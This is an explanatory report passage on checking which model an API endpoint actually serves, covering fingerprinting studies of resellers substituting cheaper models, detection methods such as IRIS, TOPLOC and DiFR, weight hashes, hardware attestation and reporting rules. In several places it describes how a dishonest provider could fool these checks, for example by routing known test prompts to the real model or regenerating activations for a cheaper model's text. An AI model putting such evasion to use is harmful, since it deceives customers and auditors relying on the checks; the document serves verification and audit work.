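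The fingerprint of an endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 matched the earlier Kimi K2. The endpoint answered without reasoning first, whereas other hosts' versions reasoned on every request. When Parikh turned reasoning off at those hosts, the three that gave usable answers also matched K2. The suspect endpoint may therefore have been running K2.5 with reasoning turned off, but K2 itself would have produced the same match, so the fingerprint is not enough to tell which model it was.

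In the third case, Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 looked more like a later release, Mistral Small 2603, in two of three runs. Mistral may have pointed the old name to the newer model, but the endpoint also added 12 tokens to every message, which might have changed the answers. The two releases share a tokenizer, so billed token counts could not show which one was running. Neither the fingerprint nor the follow-up tests could confirm a switch, although this is the kind of change that a check for version drift is meant to detect.

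The last exception, an endpoint sold as DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched a Qwen model in one run and a Grok model in the next two. It probably wasn't serving the claimed weights in their usual form, but Parikh could not identify what it was serving.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with others that claimed to serve the same model. This equality test flagged 22 endpoints, but 18 of them had the claimed model's fingerprint, so a flag alone does not show that an endpoint is serving a different model.

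### Resellers in research papers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", their term for resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in places where the developer does not sell them, without documenting where requests go. They found 17 of these services in 187 research papers. Of 92 projects using language models through an API at two major 2024 conferences, 21 had called at least one shadow API.

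From September to December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at three resellers, which they call A, E and H. They compared the 24 endpoints with the official services, using LLMmap with newer models added. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) matched the wrong model:

| Model sold | Closest match | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
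| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |

Three more endpoints matched the right model but were unusually far from its reference answers. Chance errors are unlikely to explain all these results. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged only 3% of genuine endpoints. At that rate, a set of 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false flag on average.

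But the 45.8% is not a reliable estimate of how often these resellers cheat. Seven of the eleven mismatches were between models from the same developer. A reseller has little reason to supply GPT-5 to someone paying for GPT-5 mini, so that match may well be a mistake. Answers from DeepSeek-Reasoner might look like DeepSeek-Chat's because the reseller had turned reasoning off. The researchers' trial with known models did not include endpoints that served the correct model with altered settings.

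Even the most striking result, the identification of two endpoints as GLM-4-9B, is doubtful. They scored only 2.2 to 7.8 points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME mathematics problems, and a model with nine billion parameters should have fallen much further behind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the claimed model on standard tests. It seems more likely that GLM-4-9B was only the closest model in the database, because both endpoints were much further from their closest match than the official GPT-5 was from its own.

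A correct fingerprint match can mislead too. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 83.8% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had limited the model's reasoning to save money. On one type of jailbreak, the resellers' versions had an average harmfulness score of about 0.67, compared with 0.90 for Google's. A safety tester who relied on the fingerprint would have confirmed the model's name but underestimated the risk.

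### When only some requests go to another model

A gateway, a service that gives customers one interface to many models, may send only a fraction of its requests to a cheaper one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, try to detect this with a method called IRIS. They ask for random digits or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. An answer that would be unusual for the claimed model counts as a "tell". If a share *ε* of requests goes to the substitute, the expected rate of tells is

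*f* = (1 − *ε*)*α* + *εq*,

where *α* is the rate for the claimed model and *q* the rate for the substitute. Solving for the share gives

*ε* = (*f* − *α*) / (*q* − *α*).

Suppose the claimed model produces a tell in 2% of its answers and the substitute in 60%. If 30% of requests go to the substitute, the overall rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19.4%, so a hundred answers would contain about 19 tells on average instead of two. If only 3% go to the substitute, the average is about four, which is hard to distinguish from two.

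With commercial models, IRIS detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average and raised false alarms in 1.7% of tests. These figures cover only pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the test to work. When the researchers had enrolled the substitute, they estimated its share to within four percentage points.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test models by asking them to make simple choices between letters, numbers or colours. They tested all 240 pairings of claimed model and substitute among 16 models, and report high detection rates with 250 requests per test. For the four models whose costs they calculated, a test cost less than five cents. Their results for partial substitution come from simulations that mixed stored answers in a constant ratio. A real gateway's ratio may change with the load or the customer's service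 tier, so an estimate made at one time may be wrong hours later.

Partial substitution could explain a fall from 62% to 54% on a test only if a large share of requests went to the substitute. If the substitute scored 35%, that share would have to be about 30%. A 3% share would lower the score by less than one point. So if a gateway treats all requests alike, a share too small to detect is usually also too small to affect the score much.

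### Honest changes that look like substitution

IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that served the same model, which Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute to differences in quantization and low-level software. Lu and colleagues studied this problem in *CertClaim* for coding agents, programs that use a model to read, edit and run code. An agent's provider may legitimately change the system prompt, sampling settings or reasoning mode while keeping the model.

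One study tested six published methods on an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that the researchers considered honest. Every method produced too many false positives on at least one configuration. Three of them, including Model Equality Testing and IRIS, flagged the model every time its reasoning was turned off.

As with equality tests in general, more data led to more false accusations. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with only the default configuration, quadrupling the number of coding tasks raised the average false accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

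Allowing for larger differences would not have solved the problem either. Three of the honest configurations differed more from the default than three altered versions of the model did, so a tolerance wide enough to accept those configurations would also have accepted the altered versions. One of the altered versions had been modified to stop refusing requests, which could greatly change the results of a safety test.

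CertClaim, the researchers' own method, compares the service with each permitted configuration separately. It combines several kinds of evidence, including the agent's behaviour on coding tasks, and accepts the service only if a single configuration explains all of it. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of false accusations fell from 68.6% to 1.4% when the same evidence was compared with all nine configurations instead of only the default one. CertClaim's average AUC was above 0.99, while none of the existing methods reached 0.77.

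Like API-TAIL, CertClaim needs a complete list of permitted configurations, and someone has to decide what belongs on it. Lu and colleagues treated eight-bit versions of Qwen3.5-27B as permitted but the developer's official four-bit version as a substitute. A developer could settle such cases by publishing the list with its test results.

### Which questions can a checker settle?

A provider might be able to deceive a fingerprinting test, so a matching fingerprint is evidence of a model's identity but not proof.

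If the checker who got 54% in July had used a reseller, forty one-word questions, costing a few cents, would probably be enough to show whether the reseller was serving another company's model. If the checker had used the developer's own alias, the more likely explanation would be that the alias had moved from one dated snapshot to another. While both snapshots are still available, the checker can enrol them and measure how often the method matches fresh answers to the right one. If the method does this reliably, the checker can use it to identify the snapshot the alias now points to.

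Fingerprinting doesn't work for a checkpoint that the developer tested but never released, because outsiders can't collect answers from it. If the developer shared some of the checkpoint's answers, they might still match the released model most closely, even though further training had changed the disputed score. Fingerprinting also can't reliably separate two configurations of the same weights, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because a question about birds is unlikely to trigger the safeguards that distinguish them.

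## Can hashes and secure hardware prove which weights were used?

Outsiders can only estimate from a model's answers which weights produced them, but the developer can compute a hash of the weight files. If a hash computed in March matches one computed in July, the files are the same. Showing that those files produced a particular answer is much harder.

### Computing and publishing a weight hash

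A weight hash works like Git's commit hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the size of the file. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The weights of a large model usually fill many files. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, has a format that lists every file with its own hash. The list can include the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights. If *F*₁ to *Fₙ* are the files and *h* is the hash function, the developer can hash the list itself to get one value for the whole model:

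*H* = *h*(name₁, *h*(*F*₁), …, nameₙ, *h*(*Fₙ*)).

If one file in a hundred changes, *H* changes too, and a comparison of the two lists shows which file it was.

The developer can publish *H* without revealing the weights. Nobody can reconstruct many gigabytes of weights from 256 bits, and guessing would require already having the right weights. *H* does reveal whether two products use the same files. A developer that wants to hide this can add a long random value to the list before hashing it, and later give that value to a checker.

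A bare hash doesn't show who published it. Model signing solves this by having the developer sign its list of hashes with a private key, so that anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of OpenSSF's signing tool in April 2025. The tool can also record each signature in Sigstore's public log. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes the log as append-only, so a developer that signed a hash in March could not quietly replace it in July. If the developer signs every checkpoint under the same identity, the log also makes it harder to claim later that it tested whichever checkpoint is most convenient.

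HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle, two sites that distribute models, are adopting the format. People who download a model can hash their copy and compare it with the signed list. Customers of GPT-6 Astra can't do this because they never receive the files.

### When the hash and the behaviour disagree

Comparing hashes is an exact test of whether two sets of files are the same, but a checker usually wants to know whether two systems behave the same. The two can come apart in either direction:

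| | Nearly the same behaviour | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Same hash | The provider serves the same files in the same way | The provider has changed the system prompt, a filter or a setting |
| Different hash | The provider has re-saved the files or quantized them lightly | The provider has retrained or replaced the model |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have the same weight hash if Anthropic used one file format for both, even though their scores on a programming test differ by five points.

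Hashes can also raise false alarms, because converting the weights to another file format can change every file's hash without changing any weights. Quantization does change the weights, but often with too little effect on the output for readers to notice. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four open-weight models from those of their eight-bit versions. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about as often as guessing. On the MMLU knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% in its original form and 77.8% in eight bits.

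But a checker can't assume that quantization is harmless. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4% to 15.2% after quantization. The size of the fall is uncertain because they report no variation between four runs of the quantized version, which is odd at a temperature of 0.5. The developer could avoid most false alarms by publishing a hash for every version it serves, with a note on how each version was made.

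A published hash identifies the files the developer committed to, but even a perfect match doesn't prove that those files produced the answer. A provider could publish *H* and serve different files, deliberately or because someone loaded the wrong directory.

Output-based tests can expose some of these substitutions, but Cai and colleagues conclude that no software-only method is reliable against a provider determined to cheat. Such a provider could recognise the prompts of a well-known test, send those to the real model, and send all other prompts to a cheaper one. Ruling this out requires a way to link each answer to the hash.

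### A report signed by the machine

One way is to run the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from its owner. The hardware encrypts the memory, so the company operating the server should be unable to read or alter what happens inside. NVIDIA offers this feature for its recent data-centre GPUs under the name "confidential computing". Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model endpoint with it:

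1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and hashes the core software that the machine loads.
2. That software checks the disk, which holds the rest of the system and the program that runs the model.
3. The machine opens an encrypted channel to the GPU, which protects its own memory in the same way.
4. The program hashes the weight files and checks that they are the ones that belong to the model name.
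5. The machine creates a pair of keys, and the processor signs a report that ties the public key to the software it has measured. Nobody can extract the processor's own signing key from the chip.

In remote attestation, the customer checks the signature on the hardware's report with the maker's public key, compares the measurement in the report with that of known-good software, and then connects using the key in the report. If the connection weren't tied to that key, a provider could show the report from a machine running that software while answering from another one.

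The program that loads the weights must be disclosed even if the weights stay secret, because a customer can learn nothing from the measurement of an unknown program. For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the expected hash of the weights. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues treat the model name as an alias for a particular hash. Outsiders can check whether that hash changes, but not whether it belongs to the right weights.

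Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on a single NVIDIA H100:

| Measure | Protected | Ordinary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, one request | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% longer |
| Time to first token, 64 requests at once | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second, one request | 99 | 117 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 943 | 971 | 3% fewer |

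The last row matters most to a provider, because commercial servers handle many requests at once and customers pay by the token. A 3% loss would be a modest tradeoff for knowing which weights produced a response. However, the model in this test fits on one GPU, while the largest models need many GPUs that constantly exchange data. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to the overhead of attestation for a flagship model.

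### What a customer still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the hardware maker and the measured software. This is an improvement if the hardware maker has no stake in the test result, but the protection can fail. Researchers have found ways to infer secrets from side effects of the computation, to interfere with a protected machine from its host system, and to give a processor false information about where its memory is. These flaws are especially serious here because the provider being checked often keeps the machine in its own building.

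The signed report includes the firmware version, so customers can reject versions with known flaws. But if someone discovers in June a flaw that already existed in March, nobody can be sure that an attestation from March was genuine.

Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation doesn't protect against a provider who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. A company that designed its own chips and held the signing keys could be in that position, and outsiders would then have little more than its word about which weights it used.

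The provider also decides how much of the served configuration to measure. If the router, system prompt and safety classifier run outside the protected machine, the machine's report doesn't cover them. If they run inside and the report contains one hash for everything, that hash will change with every bug fix. Customers might then see many different hashes and learn as little from them as from the 223 fingerprints that OpenAI returned for `gpt-4.1` in two months. Separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software would be more useful, because a checker could ignore changes that don't affect the claim being checked.

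### Running a safety test inside the protected machine

The same hardware can help when a developer and an auditor don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to share its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to share the test questions, because the developer could train on them. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), both send encrypted files to a protected machine. The machine hashes the model, the test code and the questions, runs the test, and publishes the score with a signed report that contains the hashes. The report goes into a public log.

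When the developer later serves the model, another protected machine fetches the report from the log. It hashes the weights it receives and stops if they don't match the tested weights. Every answer comes with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score. A checker could pass this record to a third party, who would not have to trust that the checker copied the answer correctly.

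Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested it with a four-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro Enclaves have no GPU, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed version on an ordinary GPU. The researchers paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. They report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but that figure fits the comparison between the GPU and a CPU without an enclave.

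The prototype shows that the protocol works, but it gives little indication of a commercial version's overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as small as fivefold with GPUs that support confidential computing. Cai and colleagues' H100 measurements suggest it could be far lower for a small model. For larger models, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as an obstacle in June 2025.

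If a model is too big for the audit machine, the developer can have a protected machine quantize it and sign a statement that the small version came from the large one. The auditor then tests the small version, while customers use the large one. Schnabl and colleagues present this optional step as a way to convince others that the audit is a valid approximation. It needs more caution, because the signature proves where the small model came from but not that it behaves like the large one. In their tests, the four-bit model scored 51.4% on MMLU and the uncompressed one 58.9%, partly because the two runs allowed different amounts of text. As with an early checkpoint, the developer would still have to establish a limit on how much the two models' behavior differs.

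In the prototype, Amazon both designed the protection and rented out the machines. The researchers suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can rely on the maker they trust. This makes results harder to fake, but it also increases the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the weights and the questions.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute already does some of this commercially. It runs AI requests from Apple's devices and lets outsiders inspect the software environment. Apple presents the service as a way to protect users' privacy, and Schnabl and colleagues compare the openness of their design with it. Supporting a claim about a test score would also require a public link between the score and the weights used to answer requests.

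### Proving the computation with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof could make trust in the hardware unnecessary. The provider first publishes a commitment *C* to its weights *W*, which works like a hash but has a mathematical structure suited to proofs. For a question *x* and a result *y*, it then proves that

there is a *W* such that *C* = commit(*W*) and *y* = model(*W*, *x*).

The checker learns nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. A provider that used other weights would have to break the underlying cryptography to produce a valid proof.

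To make such a proof, software has to express every step of the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers, then do a lot of cryptographic computation on them. The best-known system for language models is zkLLM. According to *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024), it takes about 15 minutes to prove one run of a LLaMA 2 model with 13 billion parameters on an input of 2,048 tokens. Running the model itself takes less than a tenth of a second per token. The proof is small, at under 200 kB.

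Two later papers may overstate how slow zkLLM is. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate, by multiplying two measured times, 986 and 803 seconds, by the number of tokens. *DiFR* repeats the calculation but identifies 986 seconds as the commitment time and 803 seconds as the proof time. A provider should need to commit to a fixed set of weights only once. The proof time, a little over 13 minutes, fits the reported time for a whole input of 2,048 tokens. Running the model once over a prompt and its finished answer gives the probabilities at every position, so in principle one proof could cover the whole answer.

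At 15 minutes per answer, proving a test with 1,000 questions would take 250 hours, or a little over ten days, on one machine. That is far too slow for ordinary customers but might be acceptable for an important safety test, especially if the checker asked for proofs of only 50 randomly chosen answers. Model size is the bigger obstacle, because if proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours per answer.

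The proof also covers a slightly different calculation from the one customers use, because GPUs work with rounded decimal numbers and the proof needs exact arithmetic. Ong and colleagues object that converting the model to exact arithmetic makes it worse and rules out the fast software that providers normally run. But *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model one layer at a time, reports almost no effect on how well the model predicts text. Its proofs total about 83 kB for a 12-layer model, though a model that size is tiny by current standards. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes even the industrial systems as early-stage infrastructure that can't simply replace ordinary serving.

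Checking only a random part of the calculation is much cheaper. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider commit to every intermediate value with a hash tree, a structure that lets it reveal single entries later without being able to change them. The checker picks a random value *aⱼ* in the output and asks for the values *aᵢ* that fed into it. With the model's true weights *wᵢⱼ* and its fixed function *φ*, the checker tests whether

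*aⱼ* = *φ*(Σ *wᵢⱼaᵢ*).

The checker then picks one of the *aᵢ* and repeats the test one layer further back, until the path reaches the input. Testing isolated values didn't work well because the differences between models usually appeared only in the late layers. A complete path links the output to the checker's question.

Preparing this evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes. A single path might miss a substitution, but the checker can test several. If each path had a 50% chance of exposing the wrong model, ten independent paths would miss it about once in a thousand times. In experiments, the test always caught models that behaved very differently.

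The method is less suitable for detecting version drift. Its security argument covers only models whose outputs differ substantially, so there is no guarantee that it can tell two successive snapshots apart. The method also reveals some of the weights and intermediate values, which the developer of a closed model may not accept.

### Rerunning the answers on a trusted copy

A checker with a trusted copy of the weights can recompute the answer and compare the results, without needing a proof of the arithmetic. Exact comparison fails because rounding differs between machines, so Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC to tolerate small differences.

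With TOPLOC, the provider records some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, from the last layer before it predicts a token. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations, which rounding disturbs least, and packs them into 258 bytes. For a test with 1,000 answers of 512 tokens each, the record would take up about 4 MB, compared with about 4 GB for all the last-layer activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

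The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through the trusted copy in one pass, which is much faster than writing the answer token by token. Computers store such numbers as an exponent, which gives the rough size, and a string of digits. TOPLOC mainly counts how many of the 128 exponents disagree:

| Comparison | Exponents that disagree |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs or with different attention software | At most 28 |
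| Limit for accepting the answer | 38 |
| Same model with a hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The gaps are wide, and TOPLOC made no mistakes in these experiments. It also detects hidden system prompts, which a weight hash can't. But the differences were much smaller when the provider used eight-bit arithmetic, and the researchers expect light fine-tuning to be hard to detect. That would make TOPLOC less useful for telling two close checkpoints apart than for catching a crude substitution.

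A provider can also get around TOPLOC by having a cheaper model write the answer, then passing the text through the real model once to get the right activations. The record would be correct even though the real model never generated the text. In a capability test, the cheaper model's score would then be attributed to the real model.

*DiFR* closes this gap by checking the choice of words too. One of its two methods, Token-DiFR, requires the provider and the checker to use the same random seed. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each token's logit and taking the highest total. With logit *ℓᵢ*, noise *gᵢ* and temperature *T*, the total is

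*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *Tgᵢ*.

The seed fixes the noise, so the checker should get the same token unless the top totals are so close that rounding changes which is larger. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5 and noise of 0.1 and 0.9, at a temperature of 1. Their totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider returns the second token. If the provider returned the first, the checker would record a gap of 0.3. A few small gaps are normal, but many gaps or large ones are evidence that the provider ran something else.

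In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. Token-DiFR could separate a four-bit version from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations as TOPLOC does, and needed only two tokens. Token-DiFR also requires the checker to know exactly how the provider draws its random numbers. At temperature zero there is no random sampling, so anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can use Token-DiFR on a commercial host today without the host's help. The method is less sensitive when the checker and provider use different GPUs. In that case, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to distinguish from rounding for one mixture-of-experts model.

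Prime Intellect, the company where most of TOPLOC's inventors work, has already used it in training a model on computers that the company didn't control. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that checking answers was up to 100 times faster than generating them. The company could check a random sample and penalise operators whose work failed. Because the operators didn't know which answers would be checked, they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

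For an open-weight model, a checker can confirm that a downloaded copy matches the published hash, rerun the prompts on it, and compare the new answers with the original ones. A match links the original answers to the hash. For GPT or Claude, only the developer and anyone it trusts with the weights could do this. The developer could check whether a cloud company serves its model faithfully, and an outside body with a deposited copy of the weights, such as a national laboratory, could check the developer.

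### Following one hash from March to July

Suppose the developer who reported 62% in March and the checker who got 54% in July had agreed beforehand on a protocol that combines a signed hash with attested machines.

In March, the developer hashes the weights before the test and signs the hash, *H*. It puts *H* in a public log and publishes it next to the score of 62%. This doesn't yet prove that the model with hash *H* scored 62%, because the developer could have tested one checkpoint and hashed another. But it does commit the developer to a precise claim that it can't change without others being able to notice.

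In July, the checker prepares a protected machine with the developer's test program and sends it the questions. The developer verifies the machine's signed report and sends the encrypted weights. The machine hashes the weights and stops if the result doesn't match *H*. If it matches, the machine runs the test, deletes the weights, and signs a statement containing *H*, the hashes of the questions and the test program, and the score. If the original test used the developer's system prompt and filters, they should be in the machine too.

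The checker then sends the same questions to the public endpoint. Each answer arrives with a signed report that gives the hash of the weights behind it. With 1,000 questions, chance is an unlikely explanation for eight points, so the checker can read the results as follows:

| Score in the protected machine | Hash from the public endpoint | Probable reason for the 54% |
|---|---|---|
| About 62% | *H* | A different prompt, filter, setting or test method |
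| About 62% | Another value | The provider now serves other weights |
| About 54% | *H* | The March score was wrong, or it came from other weights |

The second row needs one more step, because a different hash could belong to a re-saved or quantized copy. The checker can ask the developer to load those files into the protected machine and run the test again. If they also score about 62%, the change of weights didn't cause the gap.

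The parts of this protocol are at very different stages:

| Step | State |
|---|---|
| Developer signs and publishes *H* with its test results | Free tools exist |
| Checker tests the weights in an attested machine | Researchers have a working prototype for a small model |
| Public endpoint attests the same *H* with each answer | No developer of a leading closed model appears to offer this |

The missing step would also let ordinary customers check whether a test result applies to them. Ristea and Mavroudis say its main limitation is that it would require suitable hardware, a great deal of engineering, and a key management system that "does not currently exist for AI systems". Cai and colleagues also see adoption by providers as the main barrier. A provider may also dislike losing flexibility, since customers would notice every change of weights, including those it would rather not explain.

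A developer could offer attestation only on a separate endpoint for auditors. This would be cheaper and would settle disputes about which model the auditors tested. But it would not show that the public endpoint runs the same model, which the third step is supposed to establish.

Publishing *H* without attestation would take almost no work, and developers could start with their next release. Customers still couldn't verify which weights produced their responses, but an auditor could use the hash to identify a retired snapshot that the developer had reloaded. An employee, an investigator or a court with access to the files could also show that a published hash was false, which is much harder to do with a claim that a model is "the same model".

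## What do reporting standards and laws require about model versions?

Most developers' safety reports don't name the snapshot that was tested or give a hash of its weights. The new American laws on AI transparency don't explicitly require either.

### What providers disclose

To find out whether outsiders can connect a safety report to the model a company serves, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions. The nine sell API access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. These results matter most to a checker:

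| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |
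| The exact snapshot behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but doesn't link either label to a dated snapshot that customers can pin, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`.

Anthropic came closest to meeting the criterion. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier. But some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, so Abraham and Bucknall consider the criterion only partly met.

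Abraham and Bucknall also tried to trace each provider's latest safety report to a model that customers can use through the API. They call this link the chain of custody. It is complete if the report names a unique version, the API still offers that version, and the report explains the method well enough for someone else to repeat the test. They classify incomplete chains by whether the version is unspecified, the version is inaccessible, or the method is underspecified. No provider had a complete chain. They don't report how many fell into each category, but eight of the nine providers did not name the snapshot, so for most the version was presumably unspecified.

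Anthropic's result is harder to interpret. Abraham and Bucknall fault the company because customers can't verify that its API serves the tested model, but their three conditions don't require that customers be able to verify this. A provider could meet all three and customers would still have to trust its claim about which model the API serves.

The researchers also asked seven hosting companies four separate questions. Six met three of the criteria, and Fireworks met two. Only Together AI disclosed each model's quantization.

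One of the two researchers scored all the providers, and the other checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody else scored the providers independently, so it is unknown how often two raters would disagree. The paper also gives inconsistent counts, three and four, of the providers that document behaviour changes for each version.

The zeros in the table are more reliable than the total scores, which ranged from 8 out of 37 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. For every question on which all the providers scored zero, the researchers searched documentation, archived pages and appendices for a counterexample, since a single one would have refuted the finding. The totals also include points for things like notice periods and seeds, so OpenAI could come first without naming the snapshot it tested. All the scores depend on public evidence, so a provider with a zero may still have excellent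 internal records.

### May outsiders run the tests?

A provider's terms of service can forbid the independent tests that might fill these gaps. Cohere's terms ban access for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have clauses about competing products. Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking, and therefore count only three of the nine providers as permitting it.

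This count may overstate how restrictive the five with broader clauses are, since a university that repeats a safety test is not building a rival product. The only enforcement that Abraham and Bucknall describe was against a direct competitor. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Still, an ambiguous clause could deter a small research group that can't afford a legal dispute or work without its account.

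Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, researchers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose, and notify the provider within a set time.

### STREAM's rule on versions

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for reporting chemical and biological tests, has 28 criteria. Item 3(i) concerns the model version, and a report can satisfy it fully, partly or not at all. Abraham and Bucknall's description of the Claude Opus 4.7 report is detailed enough for a rough comparison with each part of the item:

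| What item 3(i) requires | Claude Opus 4.7 report |
|---|---|
| State which versions the developer tested | It names the final snapshot, and some results also draw on internal ones |
| State whether any was identical to the released version | Yes, the final snapshot |
| State whether the safeguards were complete or reduced | Some results include versions without safeguards |
| Label each test with the versions used | Met for a highest score only if the report lists the snapshots behind it |
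| Estimate the difference in capability if the developer tested only other versions | Needed only for tests that left out the final snapshot |

The report probably deserves full credit for any test that clearly included the final snapshot, because STREAM doesn't require an estimate of the difference in that case.

Reporting the highest score from several snapshots is a cautious way to rule out a danger. If that score is below the threshold and the released snapshot was among those tested, the released snapshot also scored below it. But the highest score is a poor baseline for checking whether the model has changed. Suppose five snapshots all have a true accuracy of 40%, and the developer gives each a separate test of 100 questions. The standard error of each score is about 4.9 points, and the highest of five such scores is on average 1.16 standard errors too high, so the developer would report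 about 46%. A checker who then gets 40% from the released snapshot has not found a change. Developers could help checkers avoid this mistake by printing the released snapshot's own score beside the highest one.

STREAM also lets developers choose how to identify a version. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, a fictional developer gives a name and timestamp for each version and states that one was identical to the public release of 20 January 2025. Readers would know that the result applied on launch day, but a checker six months later would have no identifier with which to call the model. The developer should add the API identifier and preferably a weight hash.

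All this information must be in the report itself, since STREAM gives no credit for details published elsewhere. For sensitive details, the developer can brief an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM covers only how developers report the tests they have run, so it sets no rule for when an update requires new tests.

### The EU's Code of Practice

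The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can do this. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the Act.

A developer that signs the Code must carry out a full risk assessment, including model evaluations, before it puts a model on the EU market. It must repeat the assessment when certain conditions in Measure 7.6 apply. That measure covers updates to the model report, which is the developer's account of its assessment for the EU's AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a significant update to an existing model as an example of when a full assessment is due. Throughout a model's life, the developer also runs lighter tests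 at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. These can depend on time, training compute or who has access to the model.

Under Measure 1.2, the developer does not have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment "that are still appropriate", which makes sense in principle. If the developer changes only the classifier that blocks hacking requests, an earlier chemistry test of the model weights alone should still hold. But if it has trained the model for another month, the chemistry result may be out of date. The measure includes no method for distinguishing these cases. A careful developer would estimate how much the update could have raised the score, as it would when relying on a test of an early checkpoint, but the measure doesn't require this.

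A developer can sometimes rely on results for a different model, too. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the developer can skip independent external evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. Comparable benchmark scores are part of that argument, but they are weak evidence on their own because two versions can score similarly and still give different answers, as versions of GPT-3.5 did on the medical exam in 2023.

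The Code's safety chapter applies to models, but developers also have to consider the software around a model and the computing power available when it answers. If a safeguard becomes much less effective, that can be a reason to review the developer's Framework, the document that describes its risk procedures, even if the weights haven't changed. But the review doesn't necessarily include a new test of the model.

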